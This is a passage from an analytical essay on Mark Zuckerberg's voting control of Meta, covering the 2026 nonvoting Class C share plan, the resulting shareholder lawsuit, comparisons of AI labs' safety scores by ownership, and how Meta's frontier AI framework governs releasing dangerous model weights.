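Antitrust law might have kept any chief executive from signing a private pact. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks much like one. A good safety reason may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that competition would endanger the public. This is presumably part of what Amodei meant by "legally challenging".

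Antitrust law didn't prevent Zuckerberg from asking Congress for an exemption, supporting a statute that bound everybody, or letting in evaluators, as Anthropic had done. He doesn't seem to have cited antitrust as his reason for refusing. He told NBC that coordination wasn't needed, an objection that would apply even if a slowdown were legal.

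## Keeping control while raising money for AI

Zuckerberg can refuse a slowdown, or change his mind and join one, as long as he holds a majority of Meta's votes. Meta's need to raise money had begun to threaten that majority, because every voting share the company sells to investors reduces his percentage of the votes. On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a plan to raise money by selling nonvoting shares.

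Meta would create a new Class C stock and give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they already hold. The company compared this to a two-for-one stock split (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). An investor's stake would stay the same size, but half of it would no longer carry votes. After the new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027, Meta could sell more Class C shares, pay employees with them or use them to buy companies. One possible use is recruiting AI stars (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*).

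The board approved the charter change on October 19. The next day, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies signed a written consent, which was the only shareholder approval Delaware law required. Meta held no shareholder meeting on the change and told the other investors they didn't need to do anything.

Those seven companies owned 315,826,951 Class B shares and had 56.1% of the votes. The figure usually given for Zuckerberg is 60.6%. The other 4.5% comes from roughly 25 million more shares that he controls, which carry ten votes each. He could leave those shares out because he needed only a majority.

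### How raising money could end his majority

Meta used to protect Zuckerberg's position by buying back its own Class A shares, which helped raise his portion of the vote from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). But Meta had bought back no shares for four quarters because it wanted the cash for AI. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its costs were 68% higher than a year before and its operating margin had halved to 20%. Including data centres and other capital projects, it had spent $2.1 billion more than it took in.

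Meta could still issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. At $580.60 a share, a price from Meta's agreement with Zuckerberg, those shares would raise roughly the $700 billion that Gerut found in Meta's filing.

The table uses the same price and assumes that Zuckerberg sells nothing.

| Money raised | His votes if Meta sells Class A | His votes if Meta sells Class C | His ownership in either case |
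|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| $100 billion | 58.8% | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| $300 billion | 55.5% | 60.6% | 11.1% |
| $700 billion | 49.9% | 60.6% | 9.1% |

Issuing Class C shares removes the limit because they carry no votes. Zuckerberg's ownership shrinks just as much, but his share of the votes stays the same.

Still, Meta could have used ordinary Class A stock for years before reaching the $700 billion limit. That autumn it offered $22.5 billion of Class A shares, alongside a separate sale of convertible preferred stock. The Class A shares would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the vote by less than half a percentage point. 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026) put all the equity financing Meta announced in October at $97.5 billion, about a seventh of the limit. The need for money doesn't explain why Meta wanted Class C stock in 2026, though it does explain why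 Meta wanted it eventually.

### A tax bill and a board dinner

A proposed California tax explains much of the timing. On November 3, the state's voters were to decide on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. To pay it, Zuckerberg might have had to sell Class B shares and lose their extra votes. Meta estimated that this could cut his voting power to about 53%, Dina reported.

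With 53% of the votes, Zuckerberg would lose his majority after Meta issued only about $170 billion of new Class A stock. Rijo thought the company needed to raise hundreds of billions. If the tax had passed, Meta might soon have had to choose between its AI plans and Zuckerberg's control.

A special committee of three directors negotiated with Zuckerberg. Its members were Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director; Charlie Songhurst, who chairs the risk and strategy committee; and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he and Zuckerberg were friends but said this wouldn't affect his judgement.

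On July 8 Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell shares, and pointed out that he had taken a salary of $1 since 2013. His lawyers asked for a pay package in early August. That month he also asked for 20 new non-voting Class C shares for every existing share, which the committee called "excessive" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). That seems fair, because only a twenty-first of his stake would have carried votes. If he had been free to sell the rest, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company.

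The committee offered a smaller dividend, just big enough to cover his tax bill, that Meta would pay only if the tax passed. The two sides had still not agreed on September 9, when Zuckerberg told directors at a board dinner that he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on September 13. He warned the committee that employees would notice and comment on the listing. CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says* described this as a threat to leave the state. He and the committee agreed on terms on September 14.

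At one point the committee's members had discussed resigning. They also tried to limit Zuckerberg's power in return for the new shares, and asked for provisions that would eventually end his special voting rights. He refused, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026), an opinion article that draws on the information statement Meta filed on November 2.

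These talks are the best available evidence of how Meta's independent directors fare when they disagree with Zuckerberg. The directors got much of what they wanted on money, bringing him down from 20 shares to one and restricting when he could sell. They got nothing on when his control would end, which matters far more for AI. They had little to bargain with, since he could replace them and vote down any charter change he disliked. Songhurst may also have to review dangerous models, and a director who has just lost an argument like this may be slower to challenge Zuckerberg again.

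Californians rejected the tax in November. By then Zuckerberg had signed the agreement, which didn't depend on the result.

### The Founder Alignment Agreement

Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's part of the deal, the Founder Alignment Agreement, which restricts his ability to sell non-voting shares while keeping all his votes.

Zuckerberg can freely sell 20% of his first Class C shares. Those shares make up half of his stake in Meta, so he can sell a tenth of the stake this way. The shareholders suing him value that tenth at about $23.8 billion. Meta calls the other 80% "stapled" to his voting shares. For every 1,000 stapled shares he sells, he must also sell 1,000 voting shares within two business days, or convert 1,000 Class B shares into Class A. He would lose 10,000 votes by selling 1,000 Class B shares and 9,000 by converting them. If he breaks the rule, he automatically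 loses the extra votes on a matching number of Class B shares, unless it was an honest mistake and he fixes it in time.

The restriction fades, however. Every quarter, another 2.5% of the original Class C shares come free, so the last of them would do so after 32 quarters, or eight years. The effect on his control is easiest to see by asking how much of his stake he could sell and still have half the votes, if Meta issued no more voting stock:

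- about 32% before Meta creates the Class C shares
- about 42% right after he receives them
- about 66% once all of them are free

Shareholders would also receive further Class C dividends each time the share price doubles from $580.60, if returns average at least 10% a year. Zuckerberg's additional shares could reduce the number of voting shares he has to give up for each stapled share he sells. With twice as many stapled shares as voting shares, for example, he would have to give up only one voting share for every two stapled shares he sold.

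The quarterly releases continue only while Zuckerberg works full-time as an executive or as executive chair of the board. The plaintiffs value the stock in each release at nearly $3 billion, so he has a strong reason to stay. He also promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company, unless there are "material unforeseen circumstances". If he left, he would lose access to cash from further releases but keep all his shares and votes.

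Meta and Zuckerberg can evidently make precise commitments when they want to. They agreed on how long he has to correct a mistaken sale (five trading days) and what he loses if he doesn't. Neither has published anything comparable about the directors' review of model releases, which he promised in August while these talks were under way.

### The same idea in 2016

Facebook had proposed non-voting Class C stock once before, in April 2016. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had promised to give away nearly all their shares during their lives, and he wanted to do so without losing control. Shen (2016) reported that the plan would also have let him keep control if he left for up to two years to take a "government position or office".

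That exception was necessary because the 2016 plan tied his control to his job. Facebook said then that it did not want its founder to keep control after he stopped leading the company, so his extra votes would have ended some time after he left that role. The directors had therefore obtained a kind of sunset clause in 2016. When the board asked for one in 2026, it didn't get it.

More than 70% of the shares held by disinterested investors voted against the 2016 plan, Libbey writes, but Zuckerberg's votes were enough to pass it. Shareholders sued. Zuckerberg was due to testify, Fast Company Middle East noted, but Facebook abandoned the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial was to start. He said the stock had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more.

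Google's founders had more success with non-voting shares. In 2012 more than 85% of the Class A votes cast were against their plan, but they pushed it through. They settled the resulting lawsuit in 2013 by accepting some protections for other investors, and issued the shares in 2014.

Meta's outside shareholders were outvoted in 2016, but the vote made the size of their opposition public. The written consent of 2026 provided no such figure. About 85% of outside votes favoured equal voting rights in May 2026, so a separate vote on Class C would probably have gone badly for Zuckerberg.

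### The new lawsuit

Two funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued in Delaware on October 27. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder, and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. They say he "bullied" the committee by threatening that, unless he got his way, he would block any sale of new voting shares and so hold up funding for Meta's plans. They argue that the threat to move was empty, because the tax would have applied to anyone living in California on January 1, 2026. They also say the committee wasn't independent of him, and note that Xu gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax.

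The claim about blocking new shares matters most for AI. If it's true, Zuckerberg was willing to put his control ahead of the computing power that he says Meta needs. The claim comes from one side in a lawsuit, though the complaint relies partly on Meta's own filing. As the point about the tax date shows, moving in September wouldn't have spared him this tax. But it could have spared him a later one, and the directors may have cared more about what a departing chief executive would do to morale.

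Meta replies that the board approved the plan unanimously on the advice of independent directors, and that all shareholders benefit if the company can raise money more flexibly. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta* (Scott, 2026) quotes its promise to "vigorously defend against these claims". The committee's toughness over the 20 shares helps Meta's case, because directors who simply obeyed Zuckerberg would have accepted his first offer.

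Since Delaware changed its corporate law in 2025, a controlling shareholder's deal has been much harder to challenge in court if informed and disinterested directors approved it in good faith. The case may therefore depend on whether Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu were really free to refuse. The plaintiffs can take some hope from the same court's recent decision to block a restructuring meant to keep the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in control. The court then let Cloudflare appeal immediately, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported.

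Meta wanted a full trial before January 19. The court refused and scheduled a hearing in early January on whether to halt the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. In November Meta agreed not to issue any Class C shares while the litigation continues. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one, with a trial in April 2027. The new charter still takes effect on January 19, according to Dobler (2026) in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*, so Meta will have the legal power to create the shares while its agreement still prevents it from issuing them.

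If the plaintiffs won, Zuckerberg would keep his current 60.6% of the votes, but the pressures that could gradually reduce his majority would return.

### How long one person will decide

Those pressures might have taken a long time to end Zuckerberg's voting majority. Meta recorded $21 billion in stock-based pay in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about $28 billion a year. If it issued that much Class A stock every year at $580.60 a share, bought none back and sold no other shares, his majority would last about 25 years. If it also sold $100 billion of Class A stock a year to pay for data centres, his majority would last between five and six years. His gifts to charity could shorten either period, since he would eventually have to sell or give away voting shares to make them.

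With Class C stock, Zuckerberg can keep his voting majority indefinitely. Meta can pay its staff and builders in these non-voting shares, and he can use them to fund much of his philanthropy.

The importance of the Class C plan for AI policy depends on when the dangerous decisions come. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that the rest of the decade would probably determine the path of superintelligence. If he was right, he would very likely have made Meta's most important decisions whether or not the company ever issued a Class C share. The plan matters more if superintelligence doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, or if the hard decisions about powerful systems continue long after someone first builds them.

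NorthStar's sunset clause, a seven-year phase-out, would have left Zuckerberg in charge until roughly 2033, which may be too late to affect the first superintelligent systems. A much earlier date would carry its own risk, because a founder who knows he is about to lose control might hurry to release what he can.

A clause that ended the extra votes when Zuckerberg died or stopped running Meta would avoid that problem and wouldn't reduce his control while he led the company. Without such a clause, he could retire as chief executive and still fire his successor for holding back a model. He was 42 when he signed the agreement, so he could have that power for decades.

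His death would not necessarily end the arrangement either, because control might pass to a successor he had chosen. Meta's other shareholders would have no say in that choice. Investors who trust Zuckerberg's judgement about AI have watched him run a company for twenty years, but his successor might have no such record.

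## Would a widely held Meta have chosen differently?

If the Class C plan survives in court, Zuckerberg can keep a majority of Meta's votes indefinitely. That matters more for AI if a Meta without a controlling shareholder would have made different decisions.

A widely held Meta would have the same apps, staff and advertising revenue, but one vote per share. Zuckerberg would still run it, and his 13.5% of the stock would carry 13.5% of the votes. He would still be the largest shareholder, well ahead of fund managers such as BlackRock, which owns about 6%. But the other shareholders could outvote him, and directors who dismissed him could expect to keep their seats.

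Removing him would still take broad agreement among shareholders. Shareholders voted about 1.89 billion shares on the disputed questions at the May 2026 meeting, not counting shares whose brokers had no instructions. A rival group of directors would have needed more than half of those votes, or about 944 million. If Zuckerberg had voted his 342 million shares for his own side, his opponents would have needed about 61% of the rest. Investors do sometimes win such fights. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates onto the company's board.

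Meta's outside investors showed little wish to remove Zuckerberg in 2026. In Meta's official count, shareholders withheld 318 million votes from him, or about 21% of the votes that weren't his own. The other 79% supported his re-election, at the same meeting where about 85% of outside votes favoured equal voting rights. Most of these investors apparently wanted the power to dismiss him but didn't want to use it yet. (They also knew that their votes couldn't change the result, so a real contest might have gone differently.)

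It makes sense to judge each decision separately, starting from the company as it was when the decision was made. A widely held Facebook might have replaced Zuckerberg after the 2018 data scandal, and nobody can say what his successor would have done about Llama.

### What investors wanted to stop in 2022

Meta's investors were probably angriest in the autumn of 2022, when Zuckerberg was spending heavily on the metaverse, virtual worlds that people enter through a headset. Meta's shares had fallen 63% since January, compared with about 30% for the Nasdaq 100 index, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Needs to Slash Metaverse Spending to ‘Get Mojo’ Back,’ Shareholder Says*.

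On October 24, Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. Altimeter owned only 0.11% of Meta. Gerstner wrote that the company had "drifted into the land of excess" (quoted by Equity Mates). Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* lists the three cuts he asked for. Two days later Meta forecast even higher spending, and the next day its shares lost about a quarter of their value.

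| What Altimeter asked for | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut the cost of staff by 20% | Announced 21,000 job cuts by March 2023, equal to a quarter of its workforce in mid-2022 |
| Cut annual capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion or less | Spent $28 billion in 2023 |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse and Reality Labs, the division behind it | Spent about $21 billion on Reality Labs in 2025 |

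Zuckerberg made the staff cuts and some of the cuts to capital spending even though nobody had outvoted him. He may have planned some of this anyway. The share price also gave him a personal reason to make the cuts. Botros (2022) reported that his wealth had dropped by more than $70 billion since he renamed the company a year earlier.

Zuckerberg ignored the cap Altimeter wanted on Reality Labs' spending. The division's costs in 2025, calculated from Meta's proxy statement, were more than four times that cap. A board that feared losing its seats would very likely have forced him to shrink the division. His votes let him protect the project he cared about most, while the falling share price was enough to change his mind about the others. Investors might have been wrong to stop him, because Reality Labs also makes the smart glasses he wants people to use for personal superintelligence.

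Gerstner argued that with a metaverse budget of only $1 billion to $2 billion, investors could "focus on the core business and the breakthroughs in AI", according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022). Investors with real power would therefore probably have pushed Meta further into AI in 2022. His proposed cut to capital spending might have worked against this, since such spending buys the data centres and servers needed to train large models.

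By 2025 Meta's expensive gamble was AI, and a chief executive whom shareholders could remove would have had more to fear than Zuckerberg did from the $214 billion fall in the company's market value that October. But Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling shareholder, were also spending enormous sums on data centres, and Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November 2025. Unlike Meta, both could rent spare computing power to cloud customers if their own models disappointed. A widely held Meta would probably have founded some kind of superintelligence lab, but with a smaller budget. Its directors would also have asked harder questions about paying $14.3 billion for a non-voting stake in Scale AI, a deal Meta seems to have made mainly to hire Alexandr Wang.

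### Whether open weights needed a controlling founder

Companies with other kinds of owners have also published their models' weights, so Meta's decision to publish Llama's may not have depended on having a founder in secure control. Microsoft has released its small Phi models, and OpenAI released two open models in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen models as one of the most widely used open families in the world. It adds that DeepSeek even publishes checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training.

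Microsoft is the only clear example of a widely held company that gives models away. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of Alibaba's directors, and DeepSeek's founder controls DeepSeek. Still, these examples show that a company can give models away without a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

It is less clear that a widely held company would give away its best model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Microsoft's Phi models are small, and OpenAI's open models were weaker than the ones it was selling. But the difference may come from what the companies sell. Microsoft and OpenAI charge for access to their best models, and in 2024 Meta didn't. Any chief executive of Meta could have made Zuckerberg's commercial case to the board, with support from the same senior scientists.

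A chief executive who could be fired would have had more to lose if the release had gone badly. Meta's chief legal officer had warned that open release could attract regulators, and after presiding over the share price collapse of 2022, such a chief executive might not have wanted to risk a scandal in 2023. So Llama 2, the first commercial release, might have come later or with stricter terms. But as far as their votes show, investors weren't asking for a delay or stricter terms.

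### What outside investors asked for on AI

Shareholders voted on AI at Meta's annual meetings in 2024, 2025 and 2026. All the proposals asked only for reports or assessments.

The 2024 proposal asked Meta to report every year on misinformation and disinformation spread or created with generative AI, including the risks to the company and "to public welfare", according to Fortune (2024). Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns, filed it with two other groups. The 2025 and 2026 proposals asked about unethical or improper use of outside data to train AI. In 2026 shareholders also voted on a data protection assessment for Meta's chatbots, and on whether Meta should study linking executives' pay to child safety.

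Zuckerberg's votes swamp the official results, but it is possible to estimate support among everyone else. Take the 2026 proposal on AI data, for which Meta counted 503,719,383 votes in favour and 4,446,931,952 against. That makes 4,950,651,335 votes in total. On the date that determined who could vote, Zuckerberg had 341,823,978 Class B shares with ten votes each, and he also controlled 639,347 Class A shares belonging to a nonprofit. Together they gave him 3,418,879,127 votes. Everyone else therefore cast 1,531,772,208 votes, and the estimate is

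503,719,383 / 1,531,772,208 = 32.9%

This assumes Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, as the board recommended, and leaves out abstentions. The last column of the table below counts each of his shares once instead of ten times, which is closer to what would have happened at a widely held Meta where he still opposed the proposals.

| Year | Proposal | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes | Support with one vote per share |
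|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 16.7% | 54% | 44% |
| 2025 | Report on data used for AI | 9.9% | about 32% | about 26% |
| 2026 | Report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% | 27% |
| 2026 | Data protection assessment for chatbots | 6.6% | 21% | 17% |
| 2026 | Report on linking pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% | 9% |

For 2024, the official percentage comes from the vote totals in Meta (2024), and the 54% is rounded from the 53.6% that Open MIC calculated in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Open MIC later put it at 56.3%, probably because it left out more insiders' shares. The 2025 figures are rougher. They use the official 9.93% from the investor network PRI's page *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and assume that Zuckerberg cast 69% of the votes, as he did in 2026.

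A majority of outside votes supported the 2024 proposal, so Zuckerberg did override his fellow shareholders on a question about AI. But even with one vote per share, it would have failed if he had opposed it. The other proposals would have lost even without his votes. Perhaps most surprisingly, the proposal on child safety and pay did worst, with just 11% of outside votes, even though the vote came two months after a New Mexico jury found against Meta. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) shows that the proposal asked only for a study. Some investors may have cared about child safety but disliked using pay to improve it.

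None of these proposals concerned catastrophic risk or open weights. Neither did the other shareholder proposals in 2026, which covered subjects from climate change to work visas. Open weights came up only when the National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the data proposal, called Meta's main models "somewhat open source" while describing how the company makes money.

Investors may still have been concerned about catastrophe. Campaign groups and small shareholders write most proposals, and a large fund that was worried could have raised the matter privately. But there is no evidence that Zuckerberg's votes were overriding shareholders who wanted Meta to be more careful with dangerous models.

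### Why diversified investors might be more cautious

In theory, large investors should have wanted Meta to choose differently. Most of them own shares in thousands of companies, so they suffer when one company profits by harming the others. Zuckerberg is less exposed to that harm because his fortune is mostly in Meta.

The invented release from the discussion of directors' duties shows the difference. It would add $5 billion to Meta's value, but had a one in a thousand chance of destroying a company worth $1.5 trillion and doing $20 trillion of damage to everyone else. Suppose that half of the outside damage would fall on other listed companies, and that an index fund owns 1% of Meta and 1% of each of them. On average, the fund gains $35 million on its Meta shares and loses $100 million on the rest, so it should oppose the release. Zuckerberg's stake in Meta gains about $470 million. (He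 would also have to live through the disaster, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

James McRitchie, a longtime shareholder activist, took an argument like this to court in 2022. His case was about social media, including teenagers' mental health and false claims about vaccines. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes "beta stewardship", supported the lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). Beta stewardship is the idea that investors should protect the whole market instead of trying to make each company worth as much as possible.

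McRitchie's argument had three steps:

1. Sensible investors diversify. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's Class A stock, and the law requires many of them to spread their money.
2. A diversified investor's returns depend mainly on the whole economy.
3. Meta's directors owe duties to its stockholders, so they must consider what Meta does to the economy. If they hold much of their own wealth in Meta, they have a conflict of interest.

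Laster (2024), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* without a trial. Meta's directors had acknowledged that they managed the company for its own benefit, and said that Delaware law required this. Laster agreed. He held that directors owe duties to people as investors in the particular company they direct, and he thought the point so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. The law firm Kramer Levin summarised the ruling as saying that directors have no duty to protect their stockholders' investments in other companies.

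Laster wrote that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that a business imposes on others without paying for them. Governments already deal with such costs through regulation and taxes. Laster doubted that giving directors responsibility for the whole economy would work better. He also said courts would have to judge whether a company's decisions had harmed the economy, which would be very difficult.

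The same rule would apply to a widely held Meta, so its directors would have no more legal duty than Meta's real directors to prevent a catastrophe for everyone else. But Laster pointed out that a company can write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. Zuckerberg's votes can block such a change at Meta, whereas shareholders of a widely held Meta could approve it if the board proposed it first.

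The votes on AI suggest that diversified investors rarely act on the theory. A fund that owns thousands of companies has little time to study one company's models, and any benefit from its work also goes to competing funds. These investors also own Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that profit from the AI boom, so a slower race could cost them money long before it prevented any harm.

The theory is more persuasive when applied to a coordinated slowdown. An index fund that owns both Meta and Alphabet gains little when one takes business from the other, so it should care less than Zuckerberg does about Meta catching up. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when he refused a slowdown in September 2026, and a fund that didn't own them would have wanted Meta to keep pace with them. No large investor is known to have asked him to accept the slowdown.

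### Labs with different owners

Another approach is to compare Meta with AI companies that have different owners. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades from seven outside experts, who judged nine companies on evidence available up to June 3. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, but the experts chose the grades. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

That index doesn't cover Microsoft, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does. It scores companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One part of the score, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results.

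| Company | Who controls it | Institute's score | Score for safety policy | Score for risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that can elect most directors | 2.66 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | 33% | 35% |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Two founders with ten-vote shares | 2.01 | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | One founder with ten-vote shares | 1.32 | 21% | 15% |
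| xAI | Elon Musk, now through SpaceX | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Not graded | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder | Not graded | 18% | 21% |
| Nvidia | No controlling shareholder | Not graded | 16% | 23% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual legal structures meant to protect a public mission, rank highest on both overall measures. On the institute's score, the companies whose founders hold voting control come next, with Meta between Alphabet and xAI. This ranking alone doesn't show that the legal structures make Anthropic and OpenAI safer.

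This table is weak evidence that a company's legal structure affects its safety grade. If you put the five graded companies in random order, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in ten. People worried about dangerous AI founded both companies. They would probably have written more careful safety policies under any structure, and they chose unusual structures because of that worry. The comparison is also slightly circular, since a company's legal structure is one of the 37 things the institute's experts consider when they grade it.

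Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are closer to what a widely held Meta would be, and their safety policies scored between 16% and 18%, against Meta's 21%. Stelling and colleagues measured only what companies had promised in writing, so a company with strong private practices and a vague policy would score badly. Meta has also replaced its policy since they scored it.

The three widely held companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, scored higher than Meta, Alphabet and xAI on risk governance but lower on identifying risks, where they scored between 7% and 14% and the other three scored 22% or 23%. You would expect ownership to matter most for governance, because a chief executive who can be fired has more reason to accept formal checks. But if ownership explained the governance scores, the same reasoning would imply that control by founders makes companies better at identifying risks. A simpler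 explanation for both results is that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have long sold to large businesses and are used to formal procedures, while the other three had done more work on advanced models of their own.

Grades can also change a lot while the same person controls the company. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking under Zuckerberg, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk.

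Competition seems to have affected companies with every kind of owner. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They also share weak or unclear checks on their leaders' decisions. The Future of Life Institute wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers, and couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top management's agreement. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had also found decision-making authority in Meta's safety framework unclear.

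There are too few companies to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of a company's founders, products and position in the race. Comparing one lab before and after it changed hands, with everything else the same, would be a better test, but no such case exists.

### A verdict on each decision

The verdicts below are judgements, and they assume that Zuckerberg was still chief executive when each decision came up.

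| Decision | What a widely held Meta would probably have done | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing Llama 2 in 2023 | The same, perhaps a little later | Moderate |
| Releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024 | The same | Low |
| Allowing romantic chatbots for teenagers | The same at first, then a quicker retreat | Low |
| Founding the superintelligence lab in 2025 | Founded a lab with less money | Moderate |
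| Keeping Muse Spark closed in April 2026 | The same | High |
| Publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | The same | Low |
| Promising the board a role in releases | Given directors a similar role, with more power to refuse | Moderate |
| Refusing a coordinated slowdown | The same | Moderate |
| Creating Class C stock to preserve control | Nothing, because there would be no control to preserve | High |

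Keeping Muse Spark closed is the easiest of the AI decisions to judge. It suited Meta commercially, there was a good safety reason for it, and the shares rose on the day. The decision to publish version 1.2 is much harder to judge. A cautious board could have accepted it because Meta had already replaced the model, but might also have asked what shareholders would gain from giving it away.

The judgment about chatbots could easily be wrong. Zuckerberg reportedly overruled safety staff himself, and a chief executive who feared the board might have listened to them. But Meta's business was doing well in 2024, and directors seldom fire a successful chief executive over a product rule they may never have heard of. A widely held Meta would probably have moved faster once the press reports appeared in 2025, since its directors would have worried about losing their seats. Companies with other owners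 have had similar trouble. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits claiming that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves.

Nvidia's chief executive, who does not have voting control of his company, took much the same position on the slowdown as Zuckerberg. This suggests that a widely held Meta would also have refused to slow down. Confidence in that conclusion is only moderate, because a board can change its mind under pressure and could have replaced a chief executive who still refused after a serious accident had frightened investors.

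One vote per share would have made the clearest difference to the board's role in releases. The directors could have refused to approve a model without expecting Zuckerberg to replace them. There is no sign that they wanted to refuse any model Meta has released, so the extra power might not have changed any of those releases.

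## Can a founder's promise to withhold dangerous weights be believed?

Meta's directors can't count on keeping their seats if they refuse a release, so the main protection against Meta releasing a dangerous model is Zuckerberg's promise not to release one. He made that promise on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, three months before Meta released Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg said he hadn't committed to "releasing every single thing that we do". He said that if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that open release would be irresponsible, "then we won't".

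Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly, and that the harms that mattered were those Meta couldn't mitigate. He was thinking of Meta's social networks, where the company had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch it.

Patel objected that anyone with the weights can undo a model's safety training. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would "try to strip out all the bad stuff" and called this an issue, but argued that it could be just as dangerous for one institution to have far more powerful AI than everyone else. He said the worry about biological weapons made sense and that developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model.

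These answers imply a stricter rule than the one Zuckerberg stated. If Meta should withhold a model whose harms it can't mitigate, and anyone who downloads the model can remove the mitigations, then Meta should never publish a model that is safe only because it refuses dangerous requests. Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion, and told Patel he was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models openly for the foreseeable future.

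### From a promise to a policy

Ten months later, Meta (2025) set out a more detailed version of the promise in its Frontier AI Framework, its response to safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the framework with Zuckerberg's well-known wish to make human-level AI openly available.

Meta starts with the disasters it wants to prevent and works backwards to "threat scenarios", which describe how someone might use a model to cause them. In cybersecurity, the 2025 scenarios were a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, automated discovery of software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find, and scams that run without human help. In chemistry and biology, Meta considered whether a model would help people with little skill make known weapons, or help experts make deadlier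 or new ones.

Meta tests how much a model would help with each scenario and assigns the model a risk level. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document in April 2026, changed what the levels mean and what Meta has to do at each one.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model high risk | It gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
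| What Meta does with a high-risk model | Keeps it unreleased and works to reduce the risk to moderate | Deploys it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| What makes a model critical | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
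| What Meta does with a critical model | Stops development until it finds adequate safeguards | Continues development only if the risk is within "acceptable levels" |
| Who decides on release | A "leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The word "uniquely" made the 2025 standard very hard to meet. Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Read literally, this definition means that if two labs each published a model that explained how to build a weapon, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could have used the other one.

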